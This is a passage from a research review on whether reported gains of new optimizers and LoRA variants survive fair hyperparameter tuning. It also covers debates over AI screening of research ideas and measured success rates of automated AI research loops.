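Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the decline came from poor settings on the larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters and used formulas to calculate the settings for larger models. The learning rate followed a theory that aims to keep the effect of each step the same as layers get wider, which requires a different formula for each optimizer. They made the shrinkage from weight decay at each step inversely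 proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup disappeared quickly when the researchers left the settings unchanged as the models grew. Scaling Muon's settings by the rule that suits AdamW reduced its speedup to below 1.1 times on the largest model.

Under-tuning a new method can therefore hide a real gain, just as under-tuning a baseline can create a false one. Wen and colleagues partly guarded against this by fitting the learning rate to each model size. But at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their predictions with a full search only for AdamW, and their procedure left Muon's weight decay fixed as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues found that doubling or halving the settings on their larger models never helped any of the optimizers, which suggests that both sides of their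 comparison were well tuned.

These speedups depend on tiny differences in loss, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At that rate, the seed-to-seed spread of 0.008 in the 300-million-parameter model described earlier corresponds to about 5% of compute at a loss of 3. A few unlucky runs could therefore hide the difference between speedups of 1.1 and 1.2, but probably not between 1.1 and 1.4.

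*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the group that first reported the decline, also points to weight decay. Many matrices in a modern language model feed into an operation that cancels out their size, so only their direction matters. An update of a given length turns a larger matrix less, and weight decay helps mainly by controlling how much each update turns the matrix. The paper's method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay with a fixed size for each matrix and a fixed length for each update. With 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again had a speedup of about 1.1 over AdamW. Muon with Hyperball reached 1.2 to 1.3, and its advantage grew with longer training. It was slightly behind at first and moved ahead as the learning rate fell, so someone comparing the methods halfway through could have rejected it.

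Hyperball's inventors were testing their own method, although against an AdamW baseline that their group had already put unusual effort into. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model, whose final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Each method was run only once, with hand-picked settings, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of model size. Still, it makes the earlier forecast look too pessimistic, at least for this version of Muon. The decline that Wen and colleagues first measured probably came at least partly from settings that did not suit larger models. No comparison with equally careful tuning goes much beyond one billion parameters.

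### Measuring time instead of data

Most of these studies count tokens or training steps, but a matrix method needs more computation for each step. The AlgoPerf competition instead measures how long each submitted optimizer takes, on fixed hardware, to reach a target score on tasks such as translation, speech recognition and image classification. In one track, entrants also supply a range of settings, and the organizers try five from that range on each task. The competition therefore treats the search range as part of the optimizer, much as Teja S and colleagues had proposed.

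*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries. A version of Shampoo won the track with tuning and trained about 28% faster than a baseline that used NAdamW. So at least one matrix method can save time as well as data, though the models tested were much smaller than today's language models. The Shampoo entry was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and won by doing reliably well on most of them. In the track without tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, training about 8% faster. It averages the model's parameters over time instead of lowering the learning rate.

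A new round in 2026 had 13 entries and nine tasks, and each entry had to use one group of settings for all the tasks. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. An AdEMAMix entry came second, but its distinguishing feature, a slower average, was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, and no task lasted much beyond 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slower average came twelfth, although it was quick on the language-modelling task, which fits the strong results that Semenov and colleagues reported for AdEMAMix.

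Muon came sixth. To see how much this depended on tuning, the researchers tried 100 groups of settings for each of four optimizers and scored them by speed, with higher scores for faster training:

| Optimizer | Best settings for each task | One group of settings for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 |

Muon was the fastest by a wide margin when each task had its own settings, but it fell slightly behind NAdamW when all tasks shared one group of settings. Dividing Muon's extra computation among the processors raised its competition score by 0.017, and changing the hyperparameters then raised it by another 0.109. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless call Muon the easiest to tune of the optimizers they tested. This is compatible with its weaker result under shared settings, because good settings for one language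 model may carry over to a larger one without suiting speech recognition.

On very small language models, Muon's extra computation can cancel its advantage. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 tuning trials each on two language models and two image classifiers, none with more than 34 million parameters. When both optimizers trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. But its updates took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. When both had the same training time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead on language. Muon also lost more from a short search. One randomly chosen trial was on average 13.7% worse than the best of the 23 for Muon, and 7.5% worse for AdamW.

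Akhtar and colleagues used Muon's basic code on a single processor and warn against applying their timings to large models. With larger batches, each update handles more examples, so its overhead matters less. Wen and colleagues cite work in which a good implementation kept the overhead per step below 10%.

Tests on larger models have given Muon more support, though not always when measured by training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared it with AdamW on image-type models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes. AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner because each step took less time, but Muon ended with the lower loss. The final result probably matters more, since an early lead often disappears as training goes on.

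Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a variant of Muon called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. Wen and colleagues describe this as the notable exception to a general lack of adoption among the new optimizers they surveyed. Kimi K2 is good evidence that the method works at that size, but it doesn't show how much compute MuonClip saved over a tuned AdamW.

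### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task, and gains here have held up less well than Muon's. Changing all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead keeps each original matrix W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces the output Wx + γBAx, where γ is a constant. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared dimension, the rank, determines how many parameters are trained. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 128 means training about one million parameters instead of 17 million.

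Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest directions of the original matrix, and its inventors reported about 10% better accuracy on school mathematics problems. DoRA learns the size and direction of each change separately, and its inventors reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how methods were tuned in 64 papers on LoRA variants. Forty-six of the papers used one fixed learning rate, and only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. The claims in those 46 papers may still be true, but readers cannot tell whether a method is better or just happens to suit the chosen learning rate.

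Lee and colleagues then tested plain LoRA and nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with learning rates spread over three orders of magnitude. At their best learning rates, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other on mathematics. They tested plain LoRA and four of the variants on three larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, and found gaps of 0.4 to 1.8 points. The accuracy of LoRA and PiSSA on mathematics problems with one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, shows how a fixed learning rate can mislead:

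| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA appears to be 50% better than plain LoRA in relative terms at the lowest of these rates, but plain LoRA is well ahead at the highest. Their best scores, 20.5% and 20.7%, differ by less than the variation between runs.

The methods need different learning rates because they start at points where the error surface has different curvature. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. A learning rate of 1/λ reaches the bottom in one step, and anything above 2/λ moves further away. Real training is more complicated, but the rule is a useful guide. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues estimated that PiSSA starts with about ten times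 the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower. The curvature estimate makes the evidence stronger than the close scores alone, since it explains why a shared learning rate would favour one method over another.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached much the same result with more variants. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, they ran over 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, covering language and images. With proper settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other hyperparameter.

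Some variants may still offer a small benefit. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, DoRA gained 1.1 points on mathematics at a rank of 8, while PiSSA was up to 1.7 points worse than plain LoRA at low ranks and slightly better at high ones. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One, but they note that its inventors reported a gain of about 2% even after trying a full range of learning rates. Some variants may also help a model keep more of what it learned before fine-tuning, which could be a reason to choose them besides accuracy on the new task.

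## Three views of what the vanished gains imply

A company could draw three different conclusions from these re-tests about its own experiments. The large-savings view is that most ideas fail for reasons a good judge could foresee, so screening could save most of the compute that experiments use. The limited-savings view is that judgment is too weak, and depends too much on running experiments, for screening to save much. The incentives view is that gains vanish because of how research is rewarded and reported, so the vanished gains are weak evidence of how many ideas are good. Few of the people discussed below would accept every part of any one view, and some of their evidence supports more than one.

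### The large-savings view

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out that many promising ideas fail, and that researchers can only find out which by building and testing them. The failures use a lot of labour and compute. A team that could tell which ideas were more likely to work, and tried those first, would waste less of both.

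AI agents have made this problem worse, because they make ideas easier to produce without reducing the compute needed to test them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of experiments on language models, which had used about 172,000 hours on H100s, a type of processor common in data centres. That is about 65 hours per experiment, while an agent can propose another plausible change with almost no compute. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that many of the ideas proposed in research loops do not improve the score. Much of the compute therefore goes to experiments that the agent discards. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, call the filtering of hundreds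 of AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck. *AIM* (2026) similarly treats choosing which ideas to explore first as part of the basic problem of automated research.

Wen, Si and colleagues argue that a language model might judge research ideas better than people do, because people build intuition slowly through experience, while a model can read huge numbers of papers and may find patterns that people miss. They trained a model on 6,000 pairs of past ideas and gave it a tool for finding papers, and it picked the better of two new ideas more often than panels of experts did. Experiment logs could add information that papers leave out. Wang and colleagues found that past records improved a model's predictions, even when the records came from other models and training setups, and they hope to train a dedicated predictor on large collections of such records. One model might learn from every experiment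 in a large company, which is more than any human researcher could follow.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people, predicts much larger gains. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Selection includes thinking of ideas, deciding which to try first and interpreting the results. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, and selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

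Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that skill at selecting experiments levels off among the best researchers, and no reason to think that people are near the limits of intelligence. They estimate that AI could eventually select experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. That is about six steps beyond the best human, each as large as the gap between the median and the best in their survey. They admit that their reasoning about the upper limit is highly speculative.

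A common objection is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job cannot help much if the other parts stay slow. If half of research time goes to running experiments, faster thinking can at most double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only while the experiments stay the same. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times as fast, even if each one took as long to run as before. A company could also use such an AI to keep its present pace with a tenth of the compute.

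*AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* makes an even bolder estimate. The median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best. By naive extrapolation, an AI with twice that lead (on a log scale) over the best employee would be 100 times better.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement. It defines a researcher's experimental taste by the compute they need to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert with half the compute has twice the taste. On its small research tasks, the best model had 2.3 times the taste of the human experts.

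### The limited-savings view

Oliver Sourbut, in *You can't skip exploration*, also thinks taste is valuable, but he stresses where it comes from and how quickly it goes out of date. He describes research taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. It includes the ability to come up with good proposals and the ability to tell good ones from bad, which he compares to the skills of a chef and a food critic. Screening needs only the second ability, and even perfect screening can't find a good idea when every proposal is poor.

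In Sourbut's model, compute and taste multiply each other. Twice the compute means twice as many experiments, and twice the taste means that useful experiments come up twice as often. Taste grows as researchers watch experiments, and it loses value as the field moves on to questions where old intuitions no longer apply. Sourbut puts this in words, but a simple version in symbols shows what follows from it. Let E be the number of experiments per year, T the level of taste, s the taste gained from each experiment, and δ the rate at which taste goes out of date. Then, in suitable units,

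useful results per year = E · T

change in T per year = s · E − δ · T

Taste stops changing when the gains equal the losses, at T = sE/δ. A model used for screening therefore gets only a temporary boost from reading every paper and log. If taste loses half its value each year, a model that starts with twice the usual level will be 50% above that level after one year and 25% above it after two.

The other is that running fewer experiments eventually lowers taste too. Suppose a screen doubles the yield of each experiment, and a laboratory therefore runs half as many. Its output stays the same at first, but taste slowly falls by half, and output falls with it. This simple version assumes that an experiment with a predictable result teaches as much as any other. Supporters of screening would deny that, since those are the experiments they want to skip.

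A laboratory could escape these limits by learning more from each experiment. Sourbut thinks this is very hard for the best human teams, but he grants that AI has an advantage because copies of a model can share what they observe and together see far more experiments than any person could. Still, even the fastest and best reasoner would have to run experiments to discover something new. He also notes that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it, and that much of an expert's taste is unwritten or secret, so a model trained on papers would miss it.

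More thinking before each experiment also brings diminishing returns. Even if an AI always recognises the best of its own proposals, the quality of that proposal improves as slowly as the best score in a long tuning search. If quality is normally distributed, going from 1,000 proposals to 10,000 improves the best one by only about 0.6 standard deviations, and the gain is smaller if the AI sometimes misjudges its proposals. Sourbut expects something similar for most plausible distributions, but he admits that real reasoning can do better, because a researcher can refine an earlier proposal instead of starting again.

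In line with this view, practitioners often report that most techniques that sound plausible don't work, that a surprising result is usually a bug, and that a good idea can take many tries before it works. If so, a failed run is weak evidence against an idea. For example, if 10% of ideas are good and a good one works on a given try only a third of the time, about 97% of first tries fail, but one failure lowers the chance that an idea is good only from 10% to about 7%. A judge trained on logs would learn from many failures that reflect the attempt more than the idea.

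Some sceptics add that better selection can't keep research accelerating. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out their case against AI improving its own software ever faster without more hardware. They argue that there is a limit to how efficient experiments can become. As the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find, so progress slows unless compute grows. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the same dispute. The scenario's supporters say that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and sceptics answer that researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are more efficient.

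### The incentives view

Re-tests usually cover only published ideas, which the original papers often compared with weak baselines. An inventor whose useless idea seems to beat a weak baseline can publish it without looking for a better idea. A re-test that removes the gain shows that a bad comparison gave the inventor a poor reason to stop searching, but it doesn't show how many good ideas the inventor would have found with a stronger baseline and a reason to keep looking.

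In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list several possible causes of poor practice in the field: rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers, and frequent conflict between good scholarship and short-term measures of success such as citations, attention and business opportunities. They say that the causes are uncertain.

Time already spent on a project also adds to the pressure to publish it. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel observes that most projects end with promising but not groundbreaking results. A researcher who had put a year into such a project would understandably try to publish it anyway. Raffel thinks coding agents could weaken this pressure, since a project that takes much less human effort is easier to abandon.

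Publication can also hide good ideas. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that the field overlooks small, clear steps when they don't come with a large system or results on leading benchmarks. If so, published work contains too few modest real gains as well as too many false ones, and re-testing could correct only the excess of false gains.

Low adoption is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Wen, Hall and colleagues, who re-tested the optimizers, say that poor evaluation undermines confidence in new methods and limits their use. A company that doesn't trust the evidence may ignore a method even if it works.

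Strong baselines make it harder for a new idea to show a gain, which lowers a laboratory's success rate. But researchers who benefit only from real improvements may choose better ideas and drop bad ones sooner, which would raise it. Re-tests of published papers can't show which effect is larger. These writers were mostly concerned with academic research, so applying their argument to a company's own experiments is an extrapolation. The strongest form of the incentives view is that a laboratory has to count its own trials to find out whether most of its ideas work.

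### Where the views disagree

Each view depends on particular answers to seven questions:

| Question | Large-savings view | Limited-savings view | Incentives view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of trials succeed? | Few, so most compute goes to failures | Possibly just as few | Re-tests can't tell; it may be very different in a laboratory with strong baselines |
| Why do ideas fail? | Mostly for reasons a good judge could foresee | Mostly for reasons that only a run reveals | Often because researchers chose them to be publishable |
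| How can progress still be fast? | A few successes are enough, and better choices would bring them sooner | Large numbers of experiments make up for weak judgment | Developers with better incentives find more real gains than papers suggest |
| How is value spread among ideas? | A judge can recognise the most valuable ideas, however rare | The most valuable ideas are rare and easy to reject by mistake | Published gains are a poor guide to the spread |
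| Can anyone predict results? | Yes, and AI can become much better at it than people | Only weakly, especially for new kinds of ideas | Perhaps, but not by learning from unreliable papers |
| Are cheap trials reliable? | Good enough to check the judge's choices, but not to catch most failures cheaply already | Often not, so full runs remain necessary | Yes, if researchers tune the baseline at the small size too |
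| Will the savings grow? | Yes, as better models become better judges | Not for long, as taste goes out of date and ideas get harder to find | Only if laboratories keep honest records of their trials |

When most trials fail, how much screening could save depends on why they fail. If 95% of trials fail because they repeat known mistakes, a well-read judge could prevent most of them. But if they fail because training becomes unstable in ways nobody can foresee, researchers have to run them to find the 5% that succeed.

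A wide spread in the value of ideas can help or hurt a screen. If good ideas are all worth about the same, wrongly rejecting one in five loses about a fifth of the benefit. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, a single wrong rejection could lose more value than the screen saves in compute. But a heavy tail also weakens Sourbut's argument about diminishing returns. Suppose ideas that are twice as good are always a quarter as common. Ten times as many proposals would then make the best one about three times as good, no matter how many the AI had already written. The screen would benefit only if the judge recognised that idea before anyone ran it.

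Laboratories already screen ideas with small runs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe teams that scale up only the ideas that succeed in them. If those runs are reliable, most failures already use little compute, and a judge that predicts them from a description adds little. Prediction would save the most where small runs are misleading or take too much compute to do for every idea.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, is more cautious on the last question. In its median case, improvements in taste alone would not keep research accelerating after full automation, although they would in 38% of its simulations.

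## How often a machine learning idea works

A short calculation shows that the same claim survival rate is compatible with very different trial success rates. The re-tests alone therefore don't establish that most ideas fail, although people often cite them as evidence for this.

### Why re-tests cannot give the success rate

Suppose 10% of the ideas a field tries really help. Experiments detect 80% of these, but 30% of the useless ideas also look good because researchers tuned them harder than the baseline. Of 1,000 ideas, 80 of the 100 good ones and 270 of the 900 useless ones show a gain. If researchers publish all 350 gains, a perfect re-test will confirm 80 of them, or 23%. Anyone who used 23% as the success rate for all ideas tried would more than double the true rate of 10%.

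Let p be the share of ideas that really help, d the share of good ideas that show a gain, and f the share of useless ideas that show one. Bayes' theorem gives

claim survival rate = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

A re-test measures only the left-hand side, and many combinations of p, d and f produce the same value. With d fixed at 80%, all of these fields have a claim survival rate of 23%:

| Ideas that really help | Useless ideas that look good | Trials that show a gain |
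|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 35% |
| 20% | 67.5% | 70% |

None of these rows is unrealistic. A careful laboratory might let through only 2.7% of useless ideas, but in the earlier example, a useless method given fifty tuning trials against the baseline's five won 91% of the time.

The last column is the missing information, which a team that logs every trial would have. If 35% of trials show a gain and 23% of those gains survive fair tuning, about 8% of trials produced a real gain that the team noticed. Dividing that 8% by the detection rate of 80% gives the original 10%. The detection rate is the hardest number to get, because someone has to go back to the failures and tune them properly.

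### Ideas that language models proposed and ran

Records that include failures are therefore more useful here than re-tests. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a language model's ideas into code and runs them. In the pre-training task, an idea had to lower the loss of a 124-million-parameter language model after 25 minutes of training. In the post-training task, it had to beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, at teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems.

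The researchers began with 50 ideas from each of several models. Whether an idea produced any result depended heavily on which model coded it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on the post-training task and 90% on the pre-training task, compared with 42% and 78% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas.

The best of 50 ideas usually beat the baseline. Sonnet's best post-training idea raised accuracy from the baseline's 48.0% to 60.4%, and Claude 4.5 Opus's best pre-training idea lowered loss from 3.255 to 3.237. The best ideas from Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, also beat both baselines, with an accuracy of 50.2% and a loss of 3.238.

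The researchers then ran a search over ten rounds, in which the models saw earlier results and could build on ideas that had worked. Each model proposed 500 post-training and 800 pre-training ideas. These are the results for ideas that changed the algorithm, counting only those that ran:

| Model | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, best | Loss, average | Loss, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | – | 3.255 | – |
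| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 60.0% | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.0% | 67.4% | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 46.5% | 61.6% | 3.419 | 3.141 |

The average algorithmic idea was worse than the baseline in all six cases, even though the models could copy earlier successes. Ideas that only changed hyperparameters were safer, with average accuracies of 44.4% to 48.4% and average losses of 3.251 to 3.329. One of these, from Sonnet, gave the best post-training result of any idea, 69.4%.

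These averages don't show how many ideas beat the baseline. GPT-5's average loss of 3.894 is roughly what would result if one run in ten had failed badly and ended at 9.7 while every other run beat the baseline by 0.01, or if nearly every idea had made the model moderately worse. Si and colleagues report averages and best scores, but the share of successes could be counted from the run records they have released.

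The pre-training baseline left a lot of room for improvement. The starting code took 35.9 minutes to reach a target loss, the best recipe from the search took 19.7, and the best human recipe at the end of 2025 took 2.1. An idea could therefore count as a success and still be far behind known methods. On the post-training task, the search did slightly better than the best student in a Stanford course, who scored 68.8%. That gap is small enough to be luck, since the search picked its winner from hundreds of ideas by their scores on the same questions.

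A good idea can also produce a failed run. One of Sonnet's ideas was to reward the model for giving varied answers to the same problem. Other researchers had published a very similar method within the previous three months, but one version of Sonnet's idea scored 19.2%, less than half the baseline. The published method may work only in the setting where it was tested, or Sonnet's version may have been poorly designed or tuned. Anyone reading a log that records only the score would count the idea as a failure in either case.

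### What a research loop counts as a success

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a research loop that tests each change by training a small language model for five minutes. According to the website Garry's List, two of Karpathy's charts show that the loop kept 15 changes from 83 experiments (18%), and 29 from 276 (11%) on a larger version of the project. Fortune (2026) reports a two-day run that produced 20 improvements from 700 experiments (3%).

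Some of these successes could be chance. Imagine a loop in which no change has any effect, so that scores differ only by noise. After n changes there are n + 1 scores, including the baseline's, and the latest is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It therefore beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). Over N changes, the expected number of "improvements" is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

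This comes to about 4 for 83 changes, 5 for 276 and 6 for 700. Karpathy's loops kept roughly three to six times as many, so most of the kept changes were probably not due to chance alone. Karpathy also applied the 20 improvements to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. That is good evidence that the changes helped as a group, but it doesn't show that every one of them helped. If they contributed equally, each was worth only about half a percent.

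The formula also shows that the success rate depends on how long the loop runs. Even if no change were a real improvement, a loop would have a success rate of about 7% over 50 changes and less than 0.1% over 10,000. Rates from short and long runs are therefore not comparable when success means beating the best score so far.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, used this definition of success for 10,469 completed experiments. Two agents, one based on Claude Opus and one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents and an automatic tuner proposed 42,042 configurations, and the system dropped three quarters of them as duplicates or low priorities. The success rate per proposal would therefore be about a quarter of the rate per experiment. The rate per idea would differ from both, because the tuner expanded each cycle's three to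 five ideas into about 25 configurations.

Many of the early jumps in Li's best score came from fixing bugs in the system rather than from better models. Li therefore based the main analysis on the 3,003 experiments that finished after the last fix, where progress was much slower. Noise probably inflated the best scores too, because they were the highest among thousands of configurations tested on only about 150 validation videos.

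In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Karpathy's for 50 attempts at training the best small language model it could in 20 minutes. It made three improvements, a rate of 6%. A loop with no useful ideas would make 3.5 on average, so the count alone is no evidence that any change helped. The size of the gain is better evidence. The loop ended at 1.020 bits per byte, where lower is better, while a single attempt by the same model scored 1.248. Competition for the processors added noise of about 0.05, much less than the 0.228 gap between these scores.

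That noise is a problem for any loop with a fixed time limit. A run that happens to get more of the machine's capacity can process more text in 20 minutes, so the loop may keep a useless change. Hogan and colleagues also ran their own, more complex system five times from the same starting information. Its best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so luck alone could make one version of such a system look clearly better than another.

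The AlphaLab system also ran experiments on forecasting exchange rates, and their success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Of the 29 experiments with valid results, seven (24%) had a positive Sharpe ratio, which compares average profit with its variability. Five (17%) scored above the best simple baseline, although the researchers had calculated the baseline's score more cautiously. AlphaLab flagged the top two as unreliable in its notes because each rested on only five trades per currency, and excluding them leaves three (10%). These rates don't count another 14 experiments that gave no valid result.

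### How noise changes the success rate

Measuring how many changes really help requires testing both the accepted and the rejected ones on new data. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this for a loop in which language models rewrite their own instructions. The loop chose among rewrites using a small set of questions, and the researchers scored every rewrite on 600 others. The loop changes instructions rather than training, but it accepts changes by the same rule that is used for training changes.

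When most changes are harmful, measurement noise makes the success rate look too high. For example, if the true effects of changes are normally distributed with a mean of −2 points and a standard deviation of 2, about 16% of changes actually help. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, about 33% will appear to help. Halving the noise lowers this to 24%.

Companies that test changes to a website on a sample of their users have the same problem. Hu and Tang point out that these product tests also involve many candidates, limited data and winners that look better than they are. In both cases, the right standard of evidence depends on how good the typical idea is. If μ is the average true effect, s the standard deviation of true effects and e that of the noise, and the errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds

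−μ·e²/s².

In the example this threshold is 8 points, and with half the noise it is 2. A team that has never counted its failures can't set the threshold properly, because the team doesn't know μ. Product tests have an advantage over many machine learning papers because their baseline is normally the version already in use. The comparison is therefore useful to the company, but the resulting success rate still applies only to one product at one time.

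In Hu and Tang's main experiments, loops that reused 16 questions overstated their final accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and loops that reused 256 questions overstated it by 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs, even though they are better in theory for single decisions. Testing the starting and final versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

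Even a real gain may come from one program rather than from the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many independent programs for the same few ideas about classifying tables of data. The programs that did best in development beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 points under one way of working and 0.80 under another. New programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35 points, respectively.

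A few tasks produced most of this difference, and it was below 0.05 points on the typical task, so the effect may be negligible in many settings. Where it is large, a loop that correctly keeps its code can still be wrong to record the idea as a success. This matters for screening because a judge usually sees a description of the idea before anyone has written the code.

### Why there is no single base rate

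How often an idea works probably depends most on the strength of the baseline. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the loops began with a one-sentence instruction, and on a question-sorting task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on it. Across all the settings they studied, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and stronger models did little better. Even these figures may be too high, because many of the apparent gains were within measurement error. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) reports a similar fall in the logs of another system, AutoSOTA, from 70% helpful changes to 43%.

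A weak start also explains how a loop can make large gains with few experiments. *TDAD* (2026) describes a loop that improved a tool for AI coding agents. It accepted four of the 15 changes it tried and raised the share of software problems solved from 12% to 60%. The first change, which cut the agent's instructions from 107 lines to 20, was the most valuable, and the loop found little more to improve after the fifth change it tried. Each test used at most 25 problems, so the exact gain is uncertain, but noise could hardly explain all of it.

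AlphaLab shows the effect of the baseline within a single project. Its agents wrote GPU programs for common operations and compared their speed with that of PyTorch's general-purpose compiler. Among the programs that gave correct answers, 83% of GPT-5.2's and 70% of Claude Opus 4.6's were faster. But for convolutions, which specialists have optimized for years, every handwritten program was slower than the existing code.

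Agents succeed much less often when they have to beat a strong baseline with something new. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent beat the strongest baseline it was given in only one of 15 attempts at a whole research project. This rate is per project rather than per idea, and many attempts failed because the agent didn't finish the work.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs in which two agents tried to improve the optimizer for a small language model. The agents set new records by tuning and combining known methods. When the researchers required every idea to be new, none improved on the baseline.

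Some of the agents' ideas may still have been good. Prime Intellect found that an agent testing a new optimizer did not always retune the learning rate first, and sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen.

These are the success rates from the records that give one:

| Setting | What counts as success | Baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rewrites of an instruction (Hu and Tang) | Better on 600 new questions | One untuned sentence | 75–100% |
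| Later rewrites (Hu and Tang) | Better on 600 new questions | Current version in the loop | 4–39% |
| GPU programs (Hogan and colleagues) | Faster, among correct programs | General-purpose compiler | 70–83% |
| Coding tool (*TDAD*) | Loop accepts the change | Weak first version | 27% (4 of 15) |
| Exchange rates (Hogan and colleagues) | Positive Sharpe ratio | None | 24% (7 of 29) |
| Karpathy's small model (Garry's List) | Loop keeps the change | Hand-tuned code | 18% (15 of 83) |
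| Karpathy's larger model (Garry's List) | Loop keeps the change | Hand-tuned code | 11% (29 of 276) |
| Karpathy's two-day run (Fortune) | Improves training | Hand-tuned code | 3% (20 of 700) |
| Loop on a 20-minute model (Hogan and colleagues) | Beats the best score so far | Loop's own best | 6% (3 of 50) |
| Whole research projects (*ResearchGym*) | Beats the baseline on the main task | Strongest one provided | 7% (1 of 15) |
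| Ideas required to be new (Prime Intellect) | Improves on the baseline | Tuned optimizer | 0% |

These rates count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only Hu and Tang's figures come from scoring every candidate on a large separate set of questions. None of the rates comes from the large training runs of a leading AI company, where baselines are probably stronger than most of those in the table. The closest comparisons are the later rewrites and Karpathy's hand-tuned code, which suggest that most trials fail once the easy gains are gone. There is too little evidence to say whether a company should expect one success in five trials or one in fifty.

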